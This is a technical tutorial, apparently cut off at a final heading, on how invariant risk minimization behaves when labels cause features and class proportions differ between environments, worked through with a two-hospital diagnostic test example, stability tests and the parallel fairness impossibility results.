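# Invariant risk minimization when labels cause features and class proportions differ between environments

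## Background: what stays stable when the label causes the features

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictive model on data from several sources so that the model uses only patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a remedy for models that perform well on data like their training data but badly elsewhere. IRM looks for evidence that gives the same probability of the label in every source. This is the right goal for some problems, but in others, such as medical diagnosis, that probability has good reason to differ between sources, and something else stays stable.

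The label, Y, is what a model predicts, such as whether a patient has a disease. The features, X, are what it predicts from, such as test results or the pixels of a scan. An *environment* is one source of data, with its own joint distribution of features and labels, P(X,Y). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) counts a hospital, a period of time or a single study as an environment. Two random halves of one hospital's records belong to the same environment because they follow the same distribution. The *class proportions*, P(Y), are the share of each label in an environment, such as the prevalence of a disease.

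We use one small example throughout. A test comes back positive in 90% of people who have a certain disease and in 30% of people who do not. In hospital A, 50% of the patients have the disease, and in hospital B, 10% do. The test and the disease are the same in both hospitals.

### Which way the causes run

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) sorted prediction problems by the direction of cause and effect. In a *causal problem*, the features cause the label. Their example is predicting splicing from a genomic sequence, meaning which pieces of the copied gene a cell will cut out and which it will join. In an *anticausal problem*, the label causes the features. When a person means to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image, so a program that reads the digit from the image infers the cause from its effect. Diagnosis from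 signs and test results is also anticausal, since the disease produces the signs.

Their argument assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how often the cause occurs. P(effect|cause) then carries no information about P(cause), and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may have stayed much the same through evolution, so a model of splicing might carry over from one species to another. In an anticausal problem, the mechanism is P(X|Y), the *class-conditional distribution*, which is the distribution of features within a class. For example, how an infection raises a patient's temperature should not depend on how many other patients in the hospital are infected.

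The stability disappears when we condition the cause on the effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) illustrates this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be similar in the two countries. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature need not be, because it also depends on how many stations each country has on its mountains.

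The principle is an assumption about nature, and the 2012 paper's evidence for it was indirect. If it holds, then in a causal problem P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), and extra examples without labels should not help a model. In an anticausal problem, P(X) and P(Y|X) both derive from the same mechanism and class proportions, so unlabelled examples might help. Schölkopf and colleagues re-examined published results on 31 regression data sets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven that they judged anticausal (p = 0.016) and made no significant difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). These results fit the principle, but the samples are small and the researchers classified the data sets themselves. The results also concern whether one distribution contains information about another, so they do not establish that P(X|Y) will stay the same from one hospital to the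 next.

### Prior shift and covariate shift

In *prior shift*, or *label shift*, the class proportions P(Y) differ between environments while the mechanism that produces the features, P(X|Y), stays the same. Medical diagnosis motivated Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) to study it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the standard example, an outbreak in which people with the symptoms become more likely to have the disease, although the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

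*Covariate shift*, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, is the natural counterpart for causal problems. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. If age and the other recorded features determine the risk, then the risk at a given age stays the same, and only the number of patients of each age changes.

The name "covariate shift" can be misleading, because the distribution of the features also changes under prior shift. In the hospital example, 60% of patients test positive in hospital A and 36% in hospital B, only because A has more sick patients. Someone who saw only the test results could not tell which of the two shifts had occurred.

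Both are also idealizations. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at another hospital because different monitoring equipment there would produce different data for the same patient. This changes P(X|Y) itself, so reweighting the examples does not help, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. They believe shifts in healthcare usually involve several components at once.

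### Bayes' rule in odds form

Under a pure prior shift, Bayes' rule tells exactly how the probability of the label must change. Let Y = 1 stand for sick and Y = 0 for healthy. For a patient with features x,

P(Y=1|x) = P(x|Y=1) · P(Y=1) / P(x)

P(Y=0|x) = P(x|Y=0) · P(Y=0) / P(x)

Dividing one line by the other cancels P(x) and leaves a statement about odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. (A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

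log [P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x)] = log [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] + log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The log-odds of the label equal the log likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds. The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more probable the feature value is among the sick than among the healthy. As *Likelihood ratios*, an article for practising clinicians, points out, this ratio does not depend on prevalence, because each half of it is a frequency within a single class. Only the prior odds depend on the hospital.

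For a positive result the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, which meets the rule of thumb in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* that a positive diagnosis usually requires a ratio of 3 or more. For a negative result the ratio is 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The prior odds are 1 in hospital A and 1/9 in hospital B.

We can check these results by counting patients. Of 1,000 patients in hospital A, 500 are sick and 450 of them test positive, along with 150 of the 500 healthy patients. So 450 of the 600 positives are sick, or 75%. Of 1,000 patients in hospital B, 100 are sick and 90 of them test positive, along with 270 of the 900 healthy patients. So 90 of the 360 positives are sick, or 25%. The same method confirms the results for patients who test negative.

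| Test result | Likelihood ratio, both hospitals | Probability of disease in A | Probability of disease in B | Log-odds in A | Log-odds in B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 3 | 75% | 25% | 1.10 | −1.10 | 2.20 |
| Negative | 1/7 | 12.5% | 1.6% | −1.95 | −4.14 | 2.20 |

A doctor who treats everyone with more than an even chance of disease should treat a patient who tests positive in hospital A but not in hospital B. The probability of disease differs between the hospitals by 50 percentage points after a positive result and 11 after a negative one, but the log-odds differ by ln 1 − ln(1/9) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in both cases. The derivation doesn't require the test to have only two outcomes. If x were a full medical image, the likelihood ratio would be far harder to estimate, but the correct log-odds in the two hospitals would still differ by 2.20 for every image,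 as long as P(X|Y) is the same in both.

The exception, which is rare in medical evidence, is when each feature value occurs in only one class. The likelihood ratio is then infinite or zero, so the class proportions make no difference. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that prior shift and covariate shift can both hold in this case, even where the label causes the features.

Clinicians carry likelihood ratios from one setting to another. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, calls them largely independent of prevalence and therefore applicable across clinical settings. They can still vary with the patients tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients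 with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with 141 to 240. Two hospitals with different mixes of blood pressure would therefore have different P(X|Y) for this test, and the gap in the log-odds would no longer be constant. In the running example, P(X|Y) is the same across environments by construction.

### What IRM requires

Arjovsky and colleagues were worried about shortcut features rather than prevalence. A *shortcut feature* is a feature whose association with the label differs between environments. In their motivating example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier learns to recognize the landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. In one country 80% of the cow pictures might show pasture and in another 90%. That difference is evidence that the association is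 unreliable, but ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), ignores it. ERM pools all the data and minimizes the average error, so it uses the pasture whenever doing so lowers that error.

IRM keeps the environments apart and splits the model in two. A *representation* Φ(X) is a function of the input that keeps some information and discards the rest, and a classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. With Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for the average loss of the combined model in environment e, the problem is

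minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every training environment e.

Minimizing the sum favours accurate models. The constraint means that, with Φ fixed, refitting the classifier on any single environment cannot improve its predictions there.

Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction for patients with the same representation value h is the proportion of them who are sick. One classifier can therefore be optimal in both hospitals only if this proportion is the same in both, for every h that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues write the condition as an equal E[Y|Φ(X)=h] in all environments, which for a label coded 0 or 1 is an equal P(Y=1|Φ(X)=h). Lopez-Paz, one of the four people who proposed IRM, writes it as a conditional independence in *Against All Likelihood* (2026): once Φ(X) is known, the environment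 carries no further information about Y. Having a shared optimal classifier is equivalent to this condition only if the classifier can take any form. In practice, most people train with IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to a single scale factor on the output.

The best-known demonstration, from the 2019 paper, uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label agrees with the digit's shape (0–4 or 5–9) in 75% of images in every environment. It agrees with the colour in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour is the better predictor in training, but its relationship to the label varies between environments, so the constraint excludes it. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9%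 in the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a model trained on greyscale images.

Later results have been mixed. Lopez-Paz now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited. But in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three collections of texts, reversed them in the test data, and found IRM ahead of ERM in all nine combinations of collection and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. They treat one of the tasks, telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, as anticausal. However, they kept the classes balanced in every environment, and the coloured digits also have the same class proportions in every environment, so neither success is evidence that IRM works across hospitals with different prevalence.

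The theory in the 2019 paper also fits causal problems better than anticausal ones. In its worked example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the amount of noise varies between environments. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. If X₂ is included, the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ change with the noise, from 0.09 and 0.91 when its variance is 10 to 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. The invariant predictor therefore keeps the cause and drops the effect, but a purely anticausal problem has only effects as features. Arjovsky and colleagues also restrict their theory to environments in which the expected label given its direct causes stays the same. If none of the recorded variables causes the label, that condition reduces to a constant E[Y], which for a 0/1 label means equal class proportions across environments. Yet the paper closes with a dialogue between two fictional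 students that presents anticausal problems, such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, as cases where searching for invariance may help.

Goddard and Xiang (2026) observe in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* that existing approaches rely either on a stable P(Y|Φ), as IRM does, or on a stable P(Φ|Y), as class-conditional matching does. Class-conditional matching trains a representation to have the same distribution within each class in all environments. Problems where some features cause the label and others are effects of it remain open in general.

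Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM's requirement conflicts with prior shift in a purely anticausal problem. P(X|Y) stays the same across environments, but by Bayes' rule the correct P(Y|X) generally changes with the class proportions, while IRM requires a P(Y|Φ) that does not change.

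## Find out whether the label causes the features and which distribution is stable

Labelled data can help show whether P(X|Y) or P(Y|X) is stable, but different causal explanations can fit the same data. It is therefore best to start by asking what produced the label and why the environments differ.

### What produced the label

In some sciences, it is clear that the label causes the features. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives the examples of inferring cosmological parameters from maps of gravitational lensing and chemical concentrations from near-infrared spectra. These problems are anticausal because a physical quantity produces the measurements and the model predicts that quantity from them.

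Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the pixels in images that people have annotated. Schölkopf and colleagues treat digit recognition as anticausal because the writer's intention causes the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues close the IRM paper with a dialogue between two students, one of whom, Eric, takes the opposite view. He argues that most supervised learning is causal because people make the labels by looking at the images, so the pixels cause the label and the model imitates the annotator. If annotators follow nearly the same deterministic procedure in every environment, P(Y|X) is stable.

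One side takes the label to be the digit the writer intended, and the other takes it to be the digit an annotator assigned. Suppose a handwritten stroke could be a 1 or a 7 and comes from a pile of letters in which 7s are unusually common. The writer is more likely to have meant a 7 than in an ordinary pile, so a model that predicts the writer's intention should adjust its predictions to the class proportions. An annotator who sees only the stroke will give it the same label in both piles, so a model that predicts the annotation should not. If the annotator knows about the pile and leans towards 7, the annotation isn't stable either. For clearly written digits, which could have come from only one class, the dispute has little practical effect.

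The same question applies to medical records. If the label is a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, Eric's argument holds and the problem is causal. If the label is the same patient's biopsy result, the tumour caused both the label and the shadow on the X-ray, so the problem is effectively anticausal. A diagnosis in hospital records may be in between, because the doctor may have used the test result to make it. In the running example, the label is the disease itself.

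Papers use the word "anticausal" in different senses, even for the same coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues derived each label from the digit, with some random errors, and then chose the colour according to the label, so the shape causes the label and the label causes the colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, call this data set anticausal because the label causes the colour, and remark that many data sets with human labels may contain no such effects of the label. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also calls the coloured digits anticausal, but there the digit label causes the whole image, including the shape. A reader should therefore check whether "anticausal" describes the shortcut or the feature that the model is supposed to use.

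### Why the environments differ

The causal direction alone does not determine which distribution is stable. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) discusses covariate shift in which an outside influence changes the features. A stable P(Y|X) then implicitly requires the features to cause the label. For example, suppose hospital B buys a faulty test kit that is positive in 60% of healthy people instead of 30%. The disease and the hospital now both affect the result. Among patients who test positive, knowing the hospital changes the probability of disease, because in hospital B the faulty kit is another likely explanation for the result. P(Y|X) would therefore differ between the two hospitals even if they had the same prevalence.

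By contrast, selecting patients by their test results changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y|X), even though the disease causes the result. Suppose a specialist clinic takes its patients from hospital A, accepting everyone who tests positive and one in ten of those who test negative. Of 1,000 patients in hospital A, the clinic accepts 450 sick and 150 healthy patients with positive results, and 5 sick and 35 healthy patients with negative results. The probability of disease is still 75% after a positive result and 12.5% after a negative one. However, 99% of the sick and 81% of the healthy patients at the clinic test positive, compared with 90% and 30% at hospital A.

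A study that recruits a fixed number of sick patients and a fixed number of healthy ones selects on the label. If it picks patients at random within each group, P(X|Y) stays the same but P(Y|X) changes. So it is worth finding out how patients entered each data set before fitting a model.

### Predicting the environment within each class

Under pure prior shift, the features of patients in the same class carry no information about which environment the patients came from. To test this, we can train a classifier to predict the environment from the features of patients in one class, then measure its accuracy on held-out patients from that class. Accuracy above chance is evidence against pure prior shift.

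This needs to be done within each class. Suppose we combine 1,000 patients from hospital A with 1,000 from hospital B, and guess "A" for every positive result and "B" for every negative one. We would be right for 600 + 640 of the 2,000 patients, or 62%, but only because hospital A has more sick patients. Among the sick, 450 of the 540 who test positive come from hospital A, as do 50 of the 60 who test negative. Both shares are 83%, so the test result doesn't help us guess the hospital. Chance here is 83% rather than 50%, because always guessing "A" is right that often.

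Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn the idea into a formal test:

1. Train classifiers to predict which of two environments an example came from, and use them to estimate how far the distributions differ on held-out data.
2. Shuffle the names of the environments among held-out examples of the same class and compute the estimate again. Repeat this many times.
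3. Count how often a shuffled data set gives an estimate at least as large as the real one. With 999 shuffles and no such case, the p-value is 1/1,000.

Shuffling within a class keeps each environment's class proportions and breaks any other link between the environment and the features. With discrete labels, this test of whether P(X|Y) is stable has a false alarm rate of at most 5% at the 5% level. The corresponding test for P(Y|X) is only approximate because it replaces the real labels with random draws from an estimate of P(Y|X), and a poor estimate can produce extra false alarms.

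Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence between two joint distributions splits in two ways:

KL(X,Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

For hospital B relative to hospital A, the total is 0.368. The first split gives 0.368 + 0, so the entire difference comes from the class proportions. The second gives 0.117 + 0.251, which looks like a change in both the features and how they relate to the label. Both splits are correct, but only the first shows that a single quantity changed.

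A classifier that does no better than chance may be weak or have too little data, while a very large sample can reveal differences too small to matter. The size of the divergence is therefore worth reporting along with the p-value. When labels from one environment are scarce, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a classifier on the features alone, which needs no class labels, and using its output to summarize them. This keeps the false alarm rate under control.

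Some labels from both environments are still necessary. Lipton and colleagues detect prior shift in unlabelled data by comparing the distribution of a classifier's predictions in the two environments. They found that this comparison sometimes also detects covariate shift and other changes, so it can show that something has changed but not which distribution has stayed the same.

### Comparing the intercepts

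A second test uses the constant difference in log-odds from the hospital example. For a two-class label, fit a logistic regression with its own intercept αₑ and slope βₑ in each environment e:

log [P(Y=1|x,e) / P(Y=0|x,e)] = αₑ + βₑx

Let x be 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. Under pure prior shift, the left side is the log likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds. With the test's likelihood ratios of 1/7 and 3, the first term is −1.95 + 3.04x in both hospitals. Matching the terms gives

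αₑ = −1.95 + log prior oddsₑ and βₑ = 3.04.

The slopes are equal, and subtracting one intercept from the other leaves only the class proportions:

α_A − α_B = log prior odds_A − log prior odds_B = 0 − (−2.20) = 2.20

Under covariate shift, P(Y=1|x) is the same function of x in both environments, so the intercepts are equal as well as the slopes, however much the class proportions differ. A faulty kit changes the likelihood ratio, which changes the slope in the example.

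| Comparison | Slopes | Intercept gap | Gap in log prior odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals A and B | 3.04 and 3.04 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Hospital A and the specialist clinic | 3.04 and 3.04 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Hospital A and hospital B with the faulty kit | 3.04 and 1.79 | 1.64 | 2.20 |

We first compare the slopes. If they agree, we refit the model with a common slope and compare the intercept gap with the gap in log prior odds, which we get by counting the classes. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, the estimated intercept gap would fall within about 0.3 of 2.20 in 95% of samples, precise enough to rule out zero. The difference between the slopes is harder to estimate, with a margin of about 0.75, because only 10 sick patients in hospital B test negative.

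For images or long lists of features, the log likelihood ratio is rarely linear in x, and a badly fitting model can produce a misleading gap. One solution is to train any model on hospital A and use its predicted log-odds as the single feature x. The model's probabilities must be well calibrated in hospital A, so that, for example, about 75% of the cases given a probability of 75% are positive. Under pure prior shift, a logistic regression on this score in hospital B should then have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.20, even if the model is not very accurate.

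The two tests can disagree because the intercept test depends only on the likelihood ratio. Suppose hospital B's camera brightens every photograph by an amount unrelated to the disease or the rest of the image. A classifier can then recognize the hospital from the brightness, even within one class, so the first test rules out pure prior shift. But within each hospital, brightness has the same distribution among the sick and the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is unchanged and the intercept test still gives 2.20. A model that ignores brightness would need only a correction for the class proportions.

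### Three causal structures

A real photograph may contain both stable evidence of the disease and shortcuts. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) works out which distribution is stable once the shortcuts are removed. Its main example is a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The model's performance varied between clinics, and possible reasons included the lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Wang and Veitch imagine that staff more often leave the light on for patients who see poorly. Brightness would then be associated with the disease, perhaps more strongly in some clinics than in others.

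There are three main assumptions. A hidden factor such as lighting affects the features but does not cause the label. The factor and the label are associated because they share an unobserved cause. Only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. The *invariant part* of the features, such as a damaged blood vessel in the photograph, is whatever would remain the same if someone changed only the lighting.

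Under these assumptions, Wang and Veitch prove that the causal graph must belong to one of three families. Their Theorem 10 gives a condition for each. In the table, Φ(X) is a representation that depends only on the invariant part, and E is the environment.

| Structure | Main causal route | Example | Condition from Theorem 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticausal | Environment → common cause → label → invariant part | Eye disease from a photograph of the retina | Φ(X) is independent of E within each class |
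| Confounded outcome | Environment → common cause → label ← invariant part | Whether readers find a product review helpful, from its text | Φ(X) is independent of E |
| Confounded descendant | Environment → common cause → invariant part → label | Disease from many measurements, including its causes and effects, with patient demographics as the confounder | Y is independent of E among examples with the same Φ(X) |

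The proof follows the arrows in the causal graph. In an anticausal problem, the environment can affect the invariant part only through the label, so the two are independent among examples with the same label. In a confounded-descendant problem, the environment can affect the label only through the invariant part, so the environment and the label are independent among examples with the same invariant part. In a confounded-outcome problem, the environment and the invariant part both affect the label but not each other, so they are independent across all examples but become dependent among examples with the same label.

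Without shortcuts, the anticausal structure reduces to prior shift and the confounded-descendant structure reduces to covariate shift. IRM's requirement fits the confounded-descendant structure, and class-conditional matching fits the anticausal one. The confounded-outcome structure is the least promising for prediction because the relationship between the features and the label can differ between environments even without shortcuts, unless further assumptions rule this out.

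Assigning a problem to a row requires judgement. Grunenwald and colleagues classify the helpfulness of book reviews as causal because a review's quality influences how helpful readers find it. Wang and Veitch accept this but add that people who engage with book reviews may be more upbeat than people who engage with electronics reviews, and so may be more generous in calling a review helpful. Grunenwald and colleagues' account is plausible for their collection, which contains only books, but the influence Wang and Veitch add is a serious concern for a model that has to work across kinds of product.

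Under Theorem 10, a representation that depends only on the invariant part must meet the condition for its structure, but a representation that meets the condition may still rely on shortcuts. A constant representation, which is useless for prediction, trivially meets the anticausal condition. Enforcing the condition from the wrong row can make a model rely more on shortcuts, and Wang and Veitch show IRM failing this way in a small simulation with unequal class proportions. They leave open how often real differences between environments fit their assumptions.

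### When shortcuts make both tests fail

In the retina example, P(X|Y) is stable for the blood vessels but not for the whole photograph. Both tests can therefore fail on the raw input even though the problem is anticausal.

In the hospital example, suppose the records also say whether staff used a portable scanner. Hospital A uses it for 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, while hospital B uses it for half of each group. Within each class, the choice of scanner is unrelated to the test result. Among the sick, the scanner helps to predict the hospital, so the within-class test rules out pure prior shift. In a logistic regression on both features, the coefficient for the portable scanner is 2.77 in hospital A and 0 in hospital B, and the intercept gap is 0.81. These numbers fit neither prior shift nor covariate shift. But the coefficient for the test result is still 3.04 in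 both hospitals, which suggests that the scanner causes the mismatch. Without the scanner feature, the intercept gap returns to 2.20.

Pixels and words don't have such convenient names. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies clinical notes from several sites, where a model may learn to associate an acronym typical of one site with high prevalence. In one example, the task is to find mentions of substance abuse. One site deliberately sampled notes likely to contain them, and prevalence there falls once the model is in ordinary use. A model that recognizes the site from its writing habits will then overestimate substance abuse in that site's notes. Tan and colleagues point out that neural networks are good at recognizing the source of data, as the 2011 "Name That Dataset" experiment showed for images.

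When raw notes or scans come from several institutions, a classifier can often tell which institution an example came from, even among examples of the same class. This rules out pure prior shift for the raw input, but the medically relevant content may still have a stable P(X|Y). The tests are more informative when repeated on expert-chosen findings, such as the number of damaged vessels, or on a learned representation. A representation trained to satisfy one of the conditions will tend to pass the matching test on its own training data, so the check should use new examples, preferably from a new environment.

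### Problems with both causes and effects

Most medical data sets mix causes of the disease with its effects. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) lists age, family history, diet and smoking among the possible causes, and symptoms, scans and blood tests among the effects. A feature that changes an effect without influencing the disease can also be grouped with the causes. When diagnosing an infection, a medicine that lowers fever might be one such feature.

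Write X_C for the causes and X_E for the effects. Bayes' rule now gives

log [P(Y=1|x_C,x_E) / P(Y=0|x_C,x_E)] = log [P(x_E|Y=1,x_C) / P(x_E|Y=0,x_C)] + log [P(Y=1|x_C) / P(Y=0|x_C)]

The last term is the log-odds for a patient with these causes, in place of the hospital's log prior odds. If the hospitals differ only in how common the causes are, neither term on the right changes, so P(Y|X_C,X_E) is stable even though some of the features are effects of the label. *Semi-Generative Modelling* reaches this result for hospitals in regions with different risk factors. The result depends on the environment having no direct influence on the effects.

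A risk factor can therefore turn the running example into covariate shift. Suppose 55% of people exposed to a chemical have the disease, compared with 5% of everyone else. In hospital A, 90% of the patients were exposed, and in hospital B, 10% were. This gives the original prevalences of 50% and 10%. If the test is equally accurate in both groups, an exposed patient who tests positive has a 79% probability of disease and an unexposed one has 14%, in either hospital.

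The intercepts for these hospitals differ by 2.20 in a model that uses only the test result, and by zero in a model that also uses exposure. P(X|Y) is stable for the test result alone but not for the test result and exposure together, since 99% of the sick patients in hospital A were exposed and only 55% of those in hospital B. Which distribution is stable therefore depends on which features the model uses. If the known causes explain why prevalence differs, including them as features makes IRM's requirement reasonable.

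Differences in the causes often explain only part of the difference in class proportions. An outbreak might raise the risk in one hospital for patients of every age and history. P(Y|X_C) and P(Y|X_C,X_E) then change, while P(X_E|Y,X_C) can remain stable. One can check whether it does by trying to predict the hospital from symptoms and test results among patients with the same label and causes. With many causes, these groups become small, and one needs a model to adjust for the causes.

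### What the data cannot settle

With data from a single environment, no test can determine whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label, because any joint distribution can be written as P(Y)P(X|Y) or as P(X)P(Y|X). *When few labeled target data suffice* calls the causal and anticausal descriptions observationally equivalent in this case.

More environments don't help if their class proportions are equal. Suppose hospital C uses the same test as hospital A and also has 50% sick patients. The two have identical joint distributions, so P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) are both stable, the within-class test detects nothing, and the intercept gap is zero under either kind of shift. Wang and Veitch make the same point about a simplified version of the coloured digits. With equal class proportions, the data fit both a graph in which the label causes the shape and one in which the shape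 causes the label. This is why researchers can disagree about the causal direction in the coloured digits without any result on the original data proving one side wrong.

Many researchers balance the classes before training, which removes the differences in prevalence that the intercept test needs. The tests should therefore use the data as each hospital collected them. If the hospitals have the same prevalence, one has to find another hospital with a different prevalence or rely on what is known about how the labels and features arose. The tests can only show which distribution was stable when the data were collected. In the specialist clinic, P(Y|X) matched that of hospital A because of how the clinic chose its patients, and a change in its admission policy could end the match.

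## Calculate what the IRM penalty does when class proportions differ

Suppose the tests point to a pure prior shift and someone trains with IRM anyway. The constraint that defines IRM then has no solution unless the features determine the label with certainty. The penalty in IRMv1, the version people use in practice, checks only one consequence of that constraint. As a result, the penalty can be positive for a predictor that is exactly right for hospital A and zero for one that is wrong in both hospitals.

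### Why no representation satisfies the constraint

Take a two-class label and a representation Φ(X) that has the same distribution within each class in hospitals A and B. Let L(h) be the likelihood ratio of a value h, and let o_A and o_B be the prior odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given h are L(h)·o_A in hospital A and L(h)·o_B in hospital B. IRM requires them to be equal:

L(h) · o_A = L(h) · o_B

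If the prior odds differ between environments, the constraint holds only at values of h where L(h) is zero or infinite, which means h determines the label.

Choosing a different Φ does not help. Under pure prior shift, every function of X has the same distribution within each class in both hospitals, so the argument applies to every Φ. Even a constant Φ, which discards all information about X, fails because the best prediction for every patient is 50% in hospital A and 10% in hospital B, and no single classifier is optimal in both. Arjovsky and colleagues do call a regression on no features invariant, though of little predictive use, but the label in their example averages zero in every environment. Wang and Veitch conclude that IRM typically allows no representation in anticausal problems.

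With more than two classes, the constraint is slightly easier to satisfy. Suppose half the patients in hospital A and a tenth of those in hospital B have a chest infection, and in both hospitals half of the infections are flu and half are pneumonia. A representation that perfectly separates infected from healthy patients but cannot tell flu from pneumonia satisfies the constraint, because an infected patient has a 50% chance of flu in either hospital. In general, the classes that remain possible at a given h must occur in the same ratio in every environment. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves the conflict for any number of classes, provided that some value of the prediction occurs in all of them. The flu example does not meet this condition because infected and healthy patients never receive the same prediction.

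*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves more generally that no representation can give Φ(X) and Y the same joint distribution in two environments with different class proportions, because the joint distribution includes those proportions and transforming X doesn't change them. The paper also argues that class-conditional matching is necessary for IRM, but its proof assumes that the class proportions differ at least as much between environments as the distribution of the representation does. The chemical exposure from the previous section breaks that assumption and satisfies IRM's constraint without class-conditional matching. Exposure rates differed by 80 percentage points between the two hospitals (90% and 10%), while prevalence differed by only 40 (50% and 10%). Where the assumption holds, a two-class IRM solution would need both class-conditional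 matching and a stable P(Y|Φ). When class proportions differ, a representation can meet both conditions only if Φ determines the label with certainty.

### The same conflict in algorithmic fairness

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness met this problem earlier. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) points out that both fields try to match a chosen statistic across the values of a variable, which is the environment in invariant learning and group membership in fairness. Two fairness criteria correspond directly to the two kinds of stability here. *Separation* requires a score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label, which is class-conditional matching. *Sufficiency* requires people with the same score to have the same probability of the label in every group, which is the condition IRM aims to satisfy.

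The conflict became a public argument over COMPAS, a score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One side wanted equal false positive rates across racial groups, and the other wanted a given prediction to be right equally often in each group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that a score can meet both criteria only if the rates of reoffending are equal or some combination of group, score and outcome never occurs. Neither condition held in the data published by the news organization ProPublica.

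A proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) needs only averages, and it carries over to the hospitals. Let y be the average predicted probability among the sick and x the average among the healthy, and suppose both averages are the same in the two hospitals. If the predictions are calibrated, they must add up to the actual number of sick patients in each hospital:

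Hospital A: 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5

Hospital B: 0.1y + 0.9x = 0.1

The first equation gives x = 1 − y, and substituting this into the second gives y = 1 and x = 0, so only a perfect predictor satisfies both.

The correct predictions in hospital A are a 75% chance of being sick after a positive test and a 12.5% chance after a negative one. In either hospital, these predictions average 69% among sick patients and 31% among healthy ones. Their overall average in hospital A is 50%, which matches the proportion of patients who are sick. In hospital B their overall average is 35%, but only 10% of patients are sick.

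### Labels that are almost certain

The conflict is milder when the features nearly determine the label. Suppose a better test were positive in 99.9% of the sick and 0.1% of the healthy. The probability of disease after a positive result would then be 99.9% in hospital A and 99.1% in hospital B. The log-odds must still differ by 2.20, but a difference of that size hardly changes a probability that is close to 1.

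*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) gives a lower bound on the separation gap, which is the average distance between the mean score for a class within one group and the mean score for the same class overall. For a score whose loss is close to the minimum, the gap is at least about C × Q, where C measures how noisy the label is given the features and Q measures how much the base rates differ. Less noise lowers the bound. For two hospitals of equal size, each using the correct probabilities for its own patients, I get a gap of 0.11 with the original test and 0.001 with the better test.

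*Beyond Impossibility* (2022) studies approximate versions of both criteria, which allow small violations. When base rates differ substantially, a predictor still needs accuracy close to 1 to satisfy both. Relaxing the criteria therefore helps with a task like reading clear digits, but much less with a test that misses one sick patient in ten.

### The IRMv1 penalty

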